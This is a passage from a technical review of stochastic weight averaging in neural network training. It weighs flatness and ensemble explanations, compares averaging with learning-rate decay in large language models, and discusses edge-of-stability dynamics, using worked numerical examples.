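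The lopsided valley also affects how to interpret the measurements along random directions. A point on the gentle side is farther from the steep wall, so it looks like a wider minimum than a point near the wall, even though both are in the same valley. He et al. produced the same illusion with two networks from one valley, one trained with large batches and the other with small batches. This is consistent with the 2018 paper, which describes SWA as finding a flatter region of the same basin, but it means that "wider optimum" describes a position within the basin rather than a different minimum.

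Nitanda, Kikuchi and colleagues (2023), in *Why is parameter averaging beneficial in SGD?*, gave a theory in which the noise itself creates the preference for flat regions. Because each step lands some random distance from where an exact step would have gone, SGD in effect descends a blurred version of the loss:

F(v) = E[L(v − αξ)] ≈ L(v) + (α²/2B) tr(HC)

Here v is the point an exact step would reach, and the other symbols are as in Mandt and colleagues' model of a noisy bowl. The extra term penalizes curvature in the noisy directions, more strongly at a high learning rate. In the one-weight example, random jolts of 0.5 to either side move the lowest point of the loss from 0 to 0.5. The reason is the same one that makes the gentle side a better place to be when the test loss shifts by an unknown amount.

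Nitanda and colleagues proved that the average can end up much closer to the lowest point of F than the iterates do. If the iterates are typically a distance D from that point, and F is regular enough there, the error of the average is of order D² plus a term that shrinks as α^1.5. In their image experiments, the average did well at learning rates that made SGD unstable. But the theorem is about the blurred training loss, so it doesn't establish whether flatter weights generalize better.

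### Direct measurements of curvature

Kaddour and colleagues measured curvature on two of their 42 tasks: a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-100, and Code2, in which a graph network summarizes Python code. For each training batch, they computed the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, which is the curvature in the direction where the loss curves most. They then took the median across batches.

| Method | Largest curvature, CIFAR-100 | Change in accuracy (points) | Largest curvature, Code2 | Change in F1 score (points) |
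|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 673 | – | 16.65 | – |
| SWA | 265 | +1.62 | 16.79 | +0.83 |
| SAM | 237 | +1.82 | 11.31 | +0.57 |
| SAM with averaging | 117 | +2.24 | 9.96 | +1.10 |

On CIFAR-100, the baseline's largest curvature was about 2.5 times that of SWA, and each reduction in curvature came with higher accuracy. On Code2, SWA improved the score without changing the largest curvature, while SAM reduced it by a third and improved the score less. SWA can therefore help without lowering the largest curvature, and a lower value doesn't reliably predict which method helps more.

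This result counts more against the simple flatness account than against the lopsided valley. The largest eigenvalue measures curvature in one direction out of millions, and only very near the point. In the one-weight example, the curvature is zero both at 0.45, which is far from the wall, and at −0.05, which is on it. When the team plotted the loss along the line between the SWA and baseline solutions, the baseline lay close to a sharp rise on both tasks. On Code2, the training loss was even lower beyond the SWA point, on the side away from the baseline, but the test loss there was worse.

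The averaged checkpoints came from the baseline's own learning-rate schedule, so these numbers may differ from what a constant learning rate would give.

The team also examined a graph network that predicts protein functions, for which SWA made results worse. On the line between the two solutions, the training loss and test loss were lowest at unrelated points. The argument for flatness depends on the test loss being a slightly shifted copy of the training loss. When it isn't, the middle of a flat training region is no more likely to have a low test loss than anywhere else.

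In *Switch EMA* (2024), Li, Tian and colleagues write that existing averaging methods reach flatter solutions but may end with worse results. They propose copying the averaged weights back into the training run after each epoch.

SWA both changes the learning rate and averages the weights, and either could cause its effects. In *Stochastic Weight Averaging Revisited*, Guo, Jin and Liu (2022) separated the two by comparing the network SWA starts from, the checkpoints it collects and the mean of those checkpoints. If the checkpoints are better than the starting network, the improvement comes from the learning rate schedule and the extra training. If the mean is better than the checkpoints, that improvement comes from averaging.

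On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, neither training further nor averaging the resulting checkpoints clearly helped when the starting network had already converged. When it had trained for only 30 epochs, the checkpoints were far better than the starting network, and their mean was better still. For a VGG-16 on CIFAR-100, further training and averaging together raised accuracy from 55.57% to 65.98%. Splitting the same amount of further training into two rounds, with the second starting from the first round's mean, gave 68.10%, but a second round didn't help converged networks. On ImageNet, the checkpoints beat the starting network for all four architectures, and averaging helped further for all but VGG-16.

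Guo and colleagues conclude that averaging reduces variance and does not always lead to wide optima. Their results support the claim about variance well. If averaging helped mainly by moving networks off the edge of a wide region, converged networks, which supposedly sit at that edge, should have gained clearly, but they did not. However, Guo and colleagues removed momentum and weight decay (a standard penalty on large weights) for this experiment, so the result may not carry over to the usual recipe, in which SWA did improve on converged training.

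The second half of the conclusion has weaker support. They computed no Hessians and mostly inferred width from test accuracy. On MUTAG, a dataset of small molecules, ordinary training reached 89% accuracy and SWA reached 84%, which they count as a failure to find a wider optimum. That inference is valid only if wider optima are always more accurate, which is the claim in dispute. Their results show that SWA can fail to help, but the averaged weights in those cases could still have been flatter.

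Zhou and colleagues measured validation loss along the straight line between neighboring checkpoints of GPT-2 Small and found it clearly lower at the midpoint than at either end. Between two averages from successive stages of training, the loss fell steadily from the older to the newer. They conclude that the unaveraged checkpoints bounce between the steep walls of a valley while the averages move along its floor. The data fit this explanation, but they also fit a symmetric bowl with noise, where the midpoint would also have a lower loss than the ends. The measurement doesn't show whether the flatness of the valley floor improves generalization.

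### Averaged weights as a substitute for an ensemble

An ensemble usually classifies better than its members do. If averaging weights gives nearly the same predictions as averaging outputs, SWA inherits the ensemble's advantage, whatever the curvature of the loss. For networks that lie close together, the two averages agree to first order, and the second-order terms give the remaining difference. With Δᵢ for the displacement of network i from the mean w̄, and M for the second derivatives of the prediction f,

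(1/n) Σ f(wᵢ) − f(w̄) ≈ (1/2n) Σ ΔᵢᵀMΔᵢ

The predictions of two ensemble members, by contrast, differ at first order in the distance between their weights. If a network with one weight w predicts w², members with weights 0.9 and 1.1 predict 0.81 and 1.21, which are 0.40 apart. Their average prediction is 1.01, while the network with the averaged weight predicts 1.00, a gap of 0.01. With weights of 0.8 and 1.2, the members' disagreement doubles to 0.80, but this gap quadruples to 0.04. This is also why averaging weights fails before averaging predictions does when a high learning rate spreads the checkpoints too far apart.

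Izmailov and colleagues tested the approximation by running Fast Geometric Ensembling for 20 epochs with a ResNet-164 on CIFAR-100. The network with averaged weights chose the same label as the ensemble for 95.26% of test images, while consecutive ensemble members agreed on at most 87.33%. The average distance between predicted probabilities was 0.079 for the averaged network and the ensemble, and 0.126 for consecutive members.

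The second comparison is less impressive than it looks, because any member of an ensemble is closer to the ensemble's mean than to another member. If the members' deviations from the mean were independent, the distance to the mean would be smaller than the distance between members by a factor of about √2, so a single member would typically be about 0.09 from the ensemble, not much farther than the averaged network. Consecutive members are probably more alike than members far apart in the run, which would raise that figure. Izmailov and colleagues don't report how close single members came to the ensemble, so the test shows that the approximation is decent but not how much averaging the weights contributed.

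The accuracy results are consistent with the ensemble account. With equal training on CIFAR-100, ensembles of 6 to 12 networks beat SWA by 0.35 points for VGG-16, 0.07 for ResNet-164 and 0.81 for the Wide ResNet. On CIFAR-10, SWA was ahead by about 0.1 points for each architecture.

Calibration also offers some support. A classifier is well calibrated if, for instance, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Ensembles tend to be better calibrated than single networks. Morales-Brotons and colleagues found that an exponential moving average reduced the calibration error of a VGG-16 on CIFAR-100 from 20.57 to 8.12, although its accuracy barely changed. They suggest the average acts as an ensemble over time. But they stopped the averaged network when its validation loss was lowest, and stopping early can reduce overconfidence by itself.

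Papers from 2026 still use both accounts. Huang and colleagues treat SWA as an ensemble that needs little compute and call the flatness account contested, while Lakshmanan connects SWA with finding flat minima. The two accounts are compatible, but the ensemble account explains the Code2 result more easily, because noise in the predictions can average out even if the largest curvature doesn't fall. In that sense, averaging reduces variance as it does in the noisy bowl, but in the network's outputs instead of its weights.

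### Curvature depends on the scale of the weights

A more basic objection is that networks that compute the same function can have different curvature. For example, a network might multiply its input by w₁ and then by w₂, with a loss of (w₁w₂ − 1)². Every pair of weights whose product is 1 gives the same predictions and a loss of zero, but the largest curvature there is 2(w₁² + w₂²), which is 4 at (1, 1) and about 200 at (10, 0.1). Dinh and colleagues showed in 2017 that rescaling weights in this way can make a flat minimum of a ReLU network arbitrarily sharp without changing its predictions. *Generalization Error in Deep Learning* (2018), a survey of the theory, concludes that different definitions of flatness can lead to very different results.

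Granziol (2020), in *Flatness is a False Friend*, replies that rescaling distorts the gradient just as badly, yet people don't treat that as a reason to reject gradient descent. In practice, training never rescales the weights in this way. The reply is reasonable for two points from the same run, but it doesn't remove the problem entirely. Where batch normalisation follows a layer, doubling the layer's weights leaves the output unchanged and divides the curvature by four. If SWA and conventional training end with weights of different sizes, that could explain part of the measured difference in width. None of the width and eigenvalue measurements above corrects for this.

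Granziol's own objection is empirical. He found that weight decay, which improves generalization, also makes solutions sharper. A ResNet-164 on CIFAR-100 reached 77.36% accuracy with weight decay and 73.12% without, but a measure that combines the curvature in all directions was 60 times larger with weight decay. This is probably because the cross-entropy loss flattens as the weights grow and the network becomes more confident, so penalizing large weights keeps the curvature high.

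Granziol also tested Gadam, an optimizer that includes weight averaging. On a VGG-16, Gadam generalized better than SGD, even though the largest curvature at its solution was almost 40 times higher. This is weak evidence about averaging alone, because Gadam's steps and weight decay also differ from SGD's.

His explanation of the weight-decay result does not account for the 2018 measurements. If a lower training loss makes a solution flatter, the SGD solution, which had the lower training loss, should have been flatter than the averaged one. Izmailov and colleagues found that the averaged solution was flatter. Averaging therefore seems to have a real effect on flatness, at least for that network.

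Evidence on whether flatness helps generalization is mixed. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (2020), which introduced SAM, cites a comparison of 40 measures in which one based on sharpness correlated best with generalization. *A simple connection from loss flatness to compressed neural representations* (2023) cites later work in which even measures immune to rescaling failed to capture the relationship. In *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization* (2023), Wen, Li and Ma found that in two-layer networks, flatness can guarantee generalization or the flattest solutions can generalize badly, depending on the data and the architecture. In some of the latter cases, algorithms that minimize sharpness still find solutions that generalize well, so something other than flatness must be helping them.

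Results from 2025 have not settled the dispute. In *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025) report from large experiments that weight decay, data augmentation and even SAM often lead to sharper minima, which can coincide with better generalization and calibration. They argue that the right amount of sharpness depends on the function the network has to learn. For example, a tight boundary between two classes can require a sharp solution even when the network generalizes perfectly.

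Shoham and Mor-Yosef (2025), in *Flatness After All?*, defend flatness with a different measure, a "soft rank" of the Hessian, which roughly counts the appreciably curved directions instead of measuring only the sharpest curvature. This measure estimated the gap between training and test performance better than the alternatives they tried, provided the network was not too overconfident. Conventionally trained image classifiers are often too overconfident, so the measure may be least reliable for the baselines usually compared with SWA.

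## Would lowering the learning rate lead to the same place?

Lowering the learning rate usually brings training to about the same loss as averaging, and probably to the same low-loss region, but not to the same point. In the noisy bowl, training can approach the averaged point by continuing with smaller steps. This is the best argument that gradient descent can reach whatever averaging finds. The argument is weaker for real networks, where averaged weights and weights trained with a decaying learning rate can differ in ways that a symmetric bowl does not allow.

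### Averaging two iterates is like halving the learning rate

Sandler and colleagues derived the equivalence from the shell on which the iterates lie at a constant learning rate. Let u and v be the displacements from the minimum of two iterates far apart in the run, both of length r. The squared distance of their mean from the minimum is

‖(u + v)/2‖² = (‖u‖² + ‖v‖² + 2u·v)/4 ≈ r²/2

The displacements u and v are almost perpendicular, so u·v is close to zero and the mean of the two distant iterates has a squared distance of about r²/2 from the minimum. Halving the learning rate gives the same squared distance, because r² is proportional to the learning rate. By the same argument, the mean of n well-separated iterates is as close to the minimum as a run at 1/n of the rate.

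In the earlier example with a million dimensions, the mean of 20 iterates was about 224 from the centre, and a single iterate had almost no chance of coming that close. At a twentieth of the learning rate, each iterate is typically about 224 from the centre.

The mean of the 20 iterates and an independent iterate at the lower learning rate are both 224 from the minimum, but in almost perpendicular directions, so they are about 316 apart.

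The match is also uneven across directions when the two iterates are not fully independent. For iterates Δ steps apart, Sandler and colleagues give the equivalent learning rate in a direction of curvature h as

α · (1 + (1 − αh)^Δ) / 2

With a learning rate α of 0.01 and 400 steps between the iterates, the lower rate needed to reproduce the average is 0.51α in directions where the curvature is 1 but 0.98α where it is 0.01, so no single lower rate reproduces the average in every direction.

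### The same updates in smaller shares

A second derivation applies to short stretches of training and makes a stronger prediction, that even the positions match. Suppose a run starts at w₀ and takes k steps with batch slopes g₁ to g_k. It ends at w₀ − αΣgᵢ, and the mean of its first and last points is

w₀ − (α/2) Σgᵢ

A run at half the learning rate would end exactly there if each batch had the same gradient along the new path as along the old one.

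Averaging every point on the path corresponds to a falling learning rate. If a single weight goes from 10 to 6, then 4, then 5, its updates are −4, −2 and +1, and the mean of the four values is 6.25. Starting from 10 and applying three quarters of the first update, half of the second and a quarter of the third also gives 6.25. The first update counts most because three of the four points come after it. An equal-weight mean therefore acts like linear decay of the learning rate. An exponential moving average leaves old updates at nearly full strength and shrinks only the most recent ones, like a run whose learning rate drops quickly at the end.

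Sandler and colleagues tested these matches with a ResNet-34 on ImageNet. At several points of a main run, they branched off short "side-trips" with the matching schedule and compared the results with averages from the main run. The side-trips for two-point and equal-weight averages lasted up to 1,000 steps, and those for the exponential average 3,000. Accuracy, training loss and validation loss matched closely in all three cases. The two-point match also held on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

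They also compared the weights of the main run's two-point average with those of a branch trained at half the learning rate, starting from step 75,000, when the main run's learning rate was 0.05. The training losses stayed close, but the weights arrived at "two distinct solutions". These were a significant distance apart, although much closer than the solutions from two runs with the same learning rate but different batches.

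The assumption of constant slopes was only roughly true. Over 1,000 steps, the slope on a fixed batch changed by less than 5% in length, and the cosine between its old and new directions generally stayed above 0.5. That is close alignment for a space with millions of dimensions, where unrelated directions have a cosine near zero. But a cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees, so two paths can still separate. The experiment is good evidence that decay and averaging reach different but nearby points with equally low loss.

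In a lopsided valley, the averaged weights would be even further from the point reached by lowering the learning rate. In the one-weight example with a steep left side and a gentle right side, the mean of the cycle was 0.45, while ever smaller steps would end at zero. Something similar may have happened in the original SWA experiments. The conventionally trained ResNet-164 ended near the edge of the low-loss region even after a full learning rate decay, while the SWA point lay well inside.

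### A river in a valley

The bowl has a minimum where the weights can settle, but a large language model is usually still improving when its training ends. *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2024) proposes a valley with steep walls and a river running along its gently sloping floor, so the weights can keep moving downstream. Formally, the river is a curve on which the gradient of the loss points along the direction of lowest curvature, and the walls are all the other directions.

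The loss at any point has a floor part, which depends on how far downstream the weights are, and a wall part, which depends on how far up the sides they are. Wen and colleagues proved, for a straight river with noise only across it, that progress downstream is roughly proportional to the sum of the learning rates so far. The wall part is proportional to the current learning rate. A high learning rate therefore moves the weights downstream quickly but also raises the wall part, so the loss doesn't yet show the progress.

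A version with two weights makes the trade-off visible. Let x be the position across the valley and y the position along it, with the loss

L(x, y) = ½x² − 0.01y

Training starts on the river at y = 0, and batch noise with a variance of 4 affects the slope in x. After 5,000 steps, the expected losses are as follows.

| Run | Floor part | Wall part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate of 0.01 | −0.005 | 0.010 | 0.005 |
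| Constant rate of 0.1 | −0.050 | 0.105 | 0.055 |
| Constant rate of 0.1, mean of 20 checkpoints from the last 950 steps | −0.045 | 0.005 | −0.040 |
| Rate of 0.1, falling linearly to zero over the last 950 steps | −0.045 | 0.009 | −0.036 |

The high-rate run has made ten times as much progress along the river as the slow one, but it looks worse until the loss from the valley walls is removed. Averaging removes it by cancelling displacements to the left and right, while decaying the learning rate shrinks the steps so that the weights settle to the valley floor. Both methods give up a little progress, because the average lies halfway back along the window it covers and a linearly falling rate covers half the usual distance in the same window. They therefore stop at the same place along the river, with slightly different leftover noise across it.

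*Through the River* (2025) also describes averaging as a way to cancel the oscillation between the valley walls without lowering the learning rate, and says that researchers often treat averaging and learning rate decay as functionally equivalent.

Wen and colleagues looked for the valley in a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights. They trained it at a constant learning rate to 25 billion tokens and measured the loss on the straight line between the checkpoints at 20 and 25 billion. The loss was lower between the checkpoints than at either end, as in a valley. They then trained from the first checkpoint for another 5 billion tokens with a decaying rate. On the line from that checkpoint to the decayed model, the loss fell smoothly all the way. So decay, at least, evidently doesn't have to cross a ridge. But the noisy bowl also predicts both curves, as it did those of Zhou and colleagues.

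Wen and colleagues also offer a reason for language models to have such a landscape. Some next words are nearly certain and others are wide open. In a toy language where each city has its own distribution of residents' names, the summed curvature of a city's part of the loss at the optimum is

1 − Σⱼ pⱼ²

where pⱼ is the probability of name j. If 99% of residents share one name and 1% have another, this is about 0.02. If two names are equally common, it is 0.5, so the uncertain city produces curvature 25 times as high. On this account, a high learning rate is good for learning near-certain facts, which lie along the river, while the final decay adjusts the probabilities of uncertain words. The toy model is much simpler than a transformer, but its loss curves resemble real ones in most respects.

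If the river bends, averaging and decay would lead to different places. The mean of points along a curve lies on the inside of the bend, partway up a wall, while a run with a decaying learning rate can follow the floor around it. If the averaging window covers a length ℓ of a river with radius of curvature R, the mean is about ℓ²/(24R) off the floor. Doubling ℓ quadruples this distance and multiplies the extra loss it causes by sixteen. The theorem for noisy training does not cover this case because it assumes a straight river.

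### Replacing decay in large language models

If averaging and learning rate decay are interchangeable, a developer could skip decay. This would be convenient because decay requires choosing when to stop training, while a run at a constant rate can continue indefinitely.

Hägele, Bakouch and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations*, compared weight averaging with learning rate decay in a language model of 210 million weights. They averaged the weights within windows of 500 steps and combined these into longer averages, which worked best when they covered 2,500 steps or fewer. Averaging at a constant learning rate lowered the loss substantially, but decaying the learning rate lowered it slightly further. The same small gap appeared when they trained models of 33 to 360 million weights for three different lengths each.

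They also found that the loss fell smoothly along the straight line from a checkpoint before decay to one after it, as in the GPT-2 experiment. Averaging also helped partway through runs with a slowly falling learning rate, where the losses of the averaged weights largely matched the final losses of shorter runs. Ajroldi and colleagues later found the same match on other tasks.

Tian, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *WSM*, turned the bookkeeping of updates around. Instead of asking which schedule an average imitates, they chose a schedule and worked out the average. Suppose the schedule multiplies the constant rate by factors w₁ ≥ w₂ ≥ … ≥ w_k, all between 0 and 1, over k successive intervals between checkpoints. The shares of the k + 1 checkpoints, from oldest to newest, are then

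c₀ = 1 − w₁, cⱼ = wⱼ − wⱼ₊₁ for j from 1 to k − 1, and c_k = w_k

Factors of 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 give the four checkpoints equal shares. A schedule that drops faster at first, with factors of 0.50, 0.29 and 0.13, gives them shares of 0.50, 0.21, 0.16 and 0.13, from oldest to newest. The oldest checkpoint gets the largest share because low factors remove most of the later updates.

The team tested this on a model with 16.3 billion weights, 1.4 billion of them active for any one token. After 10.2 trillion tokens at a constant learning rate, they continued for 400 billion tokens of high-quality data in two branches, one with decay and one without. The decayed branch reached an average benchmark score of 62.67. Merging checkpoints from the constant-rate branch gave 63.95 with equal shares and 64.06 with shares chosen to imitate the decayed branch's schedule. After fine-tuning, the merged model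 still led, 64.07 to 62.90. Each score is from the best checkpoint of its kind, and the team tried several window lengths for merging, which gave the merged models more chances to score well.

Merging and decay scored more similarly elsewhere in the run. Tian and colleagues started 100-billion-token phases of learning-rate decay at five points between 2 and 10 trillion tokens. Averaging four checkpoints from equally long stretches at a constant rate gave scores close to those from decay. Combining the methods, in either order, gave no improvement over using one alone. The team concluded that merging and decay are alternative ways to reach a similar goal.

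The two routes did not end at the same point, since models with identical weights would have had identical scores and losses. The merged model scored higher on benchmarks but also had a higher language-modelling loss, at 0.697 compared with 0.675. The team plotted one layer's weights in two dimensions and saw the decaying run move towards the merged model. This suggests that the two models are near each other, but the plot does not measure how near. The team used t-SNE, which tries to keep neighbouring points together but distorts longer distances, and a single layer may not represent the whole network.

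NVIDIA used the same formula to track the training of *Nemotron 3 Super*. The merged checkpoints' lead over the unmerged ones shrank once the learning rate began to fall, partly because decay brings the checkpoints closer together, and the two curves largely coincided by the end of the 25-trillion-token run. In NVIDIA's experiments on a smaller model, with 30 billion weights, merging beat decay when it imitated a decay phase of about 500 billion tokens, as in the WSM results, but not when it imitated one of 1 or 1.5 trillion.

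This fits a valley whose floor is nearly straight over short distances. Over longer distances, an average includes weights from too far back along the valley or cuts across its bends, while a run with a decaying learning rate keeps following the local gradient. NVIDIA cautions that it tried only one way of weighting the checkpoints and one spacing between them, so a better merge might recover the advantage.

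### What the saved checkpoints leave out

The WSM formula holds exactly for the updates a run actually made, but a run that really decayed its learning rate would have visited different points and had different gradients there. For example, with a loss of ½w², a starting weight of 1 and a learning rate of 0.5, two steps without noise take the weight to 0.5 and then 0.25. The mean of all three weights is 0.583. The matching decay schedule uses two thirds of the learning rate for the first step and one third for the second, and ends at 0.556.

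Wang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *QAM*, found shares that close this gap. The shares are the coefficients of the powers of t in the product of (1 − wⱼ + wⱼt) over all the steps. For factors of 2/3 and 1/3, they are 2/9, 5/9 and 2/9, and the merged weight is exactly 0.556. Wang and colleagues proved that these are the only fixed shares that reproduce the decayed endpoint on every quadratic loss when training uses plain gradient descent without batch noise.

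On other losses, no method can remove all of the error using the checkpoints alone. Wang and colleagues constructed two smooth, bowl-like losses that differ only by a term whose value and slope are zero at every recorded point. Gradient descent at the constant rate produces the same checkpoints on both, with the same slopes and loss values. A run with a decaying learning rate leaves the recorded path, so the extra term affects it and it ends at different points on the two losses. The distance between these endpoints shrinks with the cube of the step size, so it is negligible for small steps. In practice, though, one "step" here covers the whole interval between checkpoints, often tens of billions of tokens.

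The team also tried the new shares on checkpoints from language models with 3 and 9 billion weights. They gave lower scores than WSM's shares in 21 of 36 comparisons over short windows, but higher scores in 29 of 36 over long windows, where an error from ignoring the changed path should matter most. The team had no decayed runs to compare with, so the higher scores do not show that the merged weights were closer to those that decay would have produced.

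### Averaging on top of decay

*Terminal Shrinkage Averaging Reveals a Schedule-Estimator Interaction in LLM Pretraining* reports that averaging can still help slightly after the learning rate has decayed. Ousherovitch and Wang trained a language model with 286 million weights until the learning rate had fallen to 5% of its peak, then moved the final weights towards the mean of the last eight checkpoints. Moving them 40% of the way reduced the number of bits needed per byte of text by 0.0008, but moving them all the way increased it by 0.0007.

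They explain that averaging removes some noise from the final weights but also pulls them back towards older, less trained ones. Removing noise helps most in the first part of the move towards the average, so moving only part of the way can be best. The balance also depends on the learning-rate schedule. When they stopped the decay at 15% of the peak rate, the final weights became worse by 0.0038 bits per byte, but the partly averaged weights improved by 0.0008 ± 0.0007. All these figures are means over five runs.

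We would expect this if averaging and decay remove the same noise and each can remove part of it. For a single noisy step on a bowl-shaped loss with one weight, the researchers show that a user who averages the points before and after the step should double the step size. This agrees with the fact that averaging two points is equivalent to halving the learning rate. In a larger model, combining weaker decay with partial averaging lowered the figure from 0.7202 to 0.7196 over three runs. The gain is real but tiny, and explaining it doesn't require a region that decay cannot reach.

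### Averaging several runs

Huang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory Soup*, averaged weights across separate runs as well as within each run. They studied mid-training, a stage between general pretraining and fine-tuning in which a language model trains on selected high-quality data. Single runs stopped improving after a while and then got slightly worse, so the researchers started several branches from one pretrained checkpoint and varied the order of the data, the learning rate, its schedule, the batch size or the optimizer. They kept only branches whose training loss was within 1% of the baseline's. They averaged the checkpoints with the lowest validation loss from each branch, then averaged the results across branches.

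In a model with 7.9 billion weights, the best weight average from a single run scored 68.55 across benchmarks. Dividing the same number of training tokens among branches gave 68.72, and training every branch for the full length gave 68.96. With equal training tokens, branching gained 0.17 points, and only 0.09 in a smaller model. These scores are the best of several configurations, so the equal-token gains alone would not be convincing.

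A control experiment makes them more credible. The team compared the average of 12 checkpoints from one run with the average of six checkpoints from each of two runs, chosen from equally large pools. The two-run average was better at every training length. Pairs of branches also gained more from being combined when they had moved in more different directions (the correlation between directional similarity and gain was −0.80).

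Huang and colleagues explain the gain by splitting the variance of the weights. Some of it comes from fluctuations within a run, and some from differences that persist throughout a run and distinguish it from the others. In a quadratic bowl, averaging K checkpoints from each of N independent branches gives an expected excess loss of

bias + V_within / (N · K_eff) + V_between / N

The bias is the loss at the average position of the merged model, and K_eff is the number of independent checkpoints equivalent to K correlated ones. Suppose the bias is 1, V_within is 8 and V_between is 2. A single checkpoint then has an excess loss of 11, and the mean of eight independent checkpoints from one run has 4. Adding more checkpoints from that run cannot bring it below 3. Averaging two checkpoints from each of four runs, also eight in total, gives 2.5.

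This bears only indirectly on SWA, because its checkpoints all come from one run and share whatever persists throughout that run. Averaging them does not change V_between, and neither would lowering the learning rate at the end. The result does suggest that there are good weights between runs that a longer single run did not reach, even with its own checkpoints averaged. But an obstacle is only one possible reason. In a direction of curvature h, the effect of a run's starting point takes on the order of 1/(αh) steps to fade, so in very flat directions two branches can remain apart just because neither has had time to cross the gap.

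## What else could keep gradient descent from the averaged point?

Three other things could keep gradient descent from an averaged point, though none looks like a serious obstacle for SWA. If the point isn't a minimum of the training loss, descent won't stop there. If the loss curves too sharply around it, descent at a high learning rate can't settle there. And if descent conserves some function of the weights, it can't reach a point where that function has a different value than at the starting point.

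### Passing a point and stopping at it

A point is stationary if the gradient of the loss there is zero, so a step of gradient descent doesn't move the weights. An average of noisy checkpoints is almost never stationary, even in a perfectly quadratic bowl, because averaging doesn't remove all the noise. If the remaining noise displaces the average from the minimum by δ, the gradient there is Hδ, where H is the Hessian of the loss.

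Izmailov and colleagues inferred from SWA's slightly higher training loss that its solution is not a local optimum. (They use "optima" in their title to mean only the points where a procedure ends up.) The loss they plotted includes the weight-decay penalty, so the difference doesn't come from leaving out part of what training minimizes. A higher loss alone is weak evidence, since a network can have several minima with different losses. He and colleagues found stronger evidence when they continued training from an averaged point and SGD moved away to a lower training loss. On the Code2 task, Kaddour and colleagues measured a training loss of 0.0661 at the SWA point and 0.0609 at the lowest point on a plane through it, so that average was close to a minimum but not at one.

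All this keeps descent from stopping at the average, but descent can still pass through it. In the lopsided valley with a slope of −10 on the left and 1 on the right, the mean of the cycle was 0.45. With a learning rate of 0.1, a run coming down the gentle side from 0.55 moves to 0.45 and then to 0.35. Stopping the run at 0.45 would give exactly the averaged weight.

Every non-stationary point lies on the path of some run, at least in the limit of infinitely small steps. Following the slope uphill from the point for a while leads to a start for such a run. But that start may be nothing like the ones people use, and any one path covers very little of the weight space. In a round bowl centred on (0, 0), for example, descent from (4, 2) passes through (2, 1) but misses (2, 0). Nearly every SWA average is probably non-stationary, but this only explains why training would leave the average. That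 matters little in practice, because SWA keeps a copy of the average and doesn't need training to stay there.

### Too sharp for the learning rate

Take a parabola with the loss ½hw², where h is the curvature. The slope at w is hw, so a step with learning rate α gives

w ← w − αhw = (1 − αh)w

Each step multiplies the weight by the same factor. The weight shrinks towards the minimum only if that factor lies between −1 and 1, which requires

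h < 2/α

With a learning rate of 0.1, the limit is 20.

| Curvature | Factor per step | Weight over four steps |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125, 0.0625 |
| 15 | −0.5 | 1, −0.5, 0.25, −0.125, 0.0625 |
| 20 | −1 | 1, −1, 1, −1, 1 |
| 25 | −1.5 | 1, −1.5, 2.25, −3.375, 5.0625 |

In many dimensions, the same limit applies separately to the curvature along each eigenvector of the Hessian, so gradient descent is stable only if the largest curvature is below it. Momentum raises the limit, to 3.8/α with a typical coefficient of 0.9.

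An average can lie beyond the limit even when the iterates that went into it do not. Regis and Chewi (2026), in *Rod Flow*, analyze a family of losses that includes

L(w) = 12.5w² − 1.25w⁴

The slope is 25w − 5w³. At w = 1 it is 20, so a step with learning rate 0.1 lands on −1, and the next step returns to 1. Runs that start near zero, but not exactly at it, end up in this two-step cycle. The curvature is 10 at both ends of the cycle and 25 at their mean, zero, which is also the minimum. Averaging two successive iterates of the cycle therefore gives a point where descent at this learning rate cannot settle. Descent can settle there once the learning rate is below 0.08. The example only makes sense near the minimum, because the loss falls without limit far from zero.

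### The edge of stability

Real networks often train close to the limit. Jeremy Cohen and colleagues found in 2021 that when they trained networks on all the data at once, without batch noise, the largest curvature tended to rise until it reached 2/α and then hovered there. They called this the edge of stability.

A simplified version of an example by Berthier (2026), in *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*, shows what holds the curvature in place. Let the loss be

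L(x, y) = ½yx² − 0.01y

This is a valley along the y-axis whose walls steepen downstream. On the floor, where x = 0, the curvature across the valley is y. With a learning rate of 0.3, y grows by 0.003 per step until it reaches the limit of about 6.7. Past the limit, x swings from side to side and the swings grow. But the slope in y is ½x² − 0.01, so large swings push y back down. The two terms cancel when x² averages 0.02, and y then fluctuates around 6.7, even though the loss on the floor keeps falling farther downstream. (Berthier's version has two extra terms, which keep x from shrinking to almost nothing before y reaches the limit and let the fluctuations die down.)

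Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, turned this mechanism into a description of the average path. Suppose the weights oscillate around w̄ in the direction of largest curvature, with variance σ². Write S for that largest curvature. Expanding the slope around w̄ and averaging over the oscillation gives

average slope ≈ ∇L(w̄) + ½σ²∇S(w̄)

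The term linear in the displacement averages to zero, but the quadratic one doesn't. The average position therefore moves as if training also penalized curvature. When S is at the limit and ordinary descent would raise it further, only one variance keeps it there:

σ² = −2 ∇S·∇L / ‖∇S‖²

In the valley example this gives 0.02, as before. The resulting smooth path, called the central flow, is ordinary continuous descent, except that it moves along the boundary of the region where S is at most 2/α instead of crossing it.

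Cohen and colleagues trained a vision transformer on part of CIFAR-10 with a learning rate of 0.01, which set the curvature limit at 200. The curvature in one direction reached this limit at about step 2,900, and in a second direction at about step 3,600. The central flow stayed close to the real run throughout, while ordinary continuous descent drifted away from it. The central flow also predicted the size of the oscillations. The loss along the central flow never rises, and it was consistently lower than the loss at the iterates. They compare this loss to that of an exponential moving average, or to the loss after the learning rate has decayed. The approximation got worse at very large learning rates and after large spikes in the loss.

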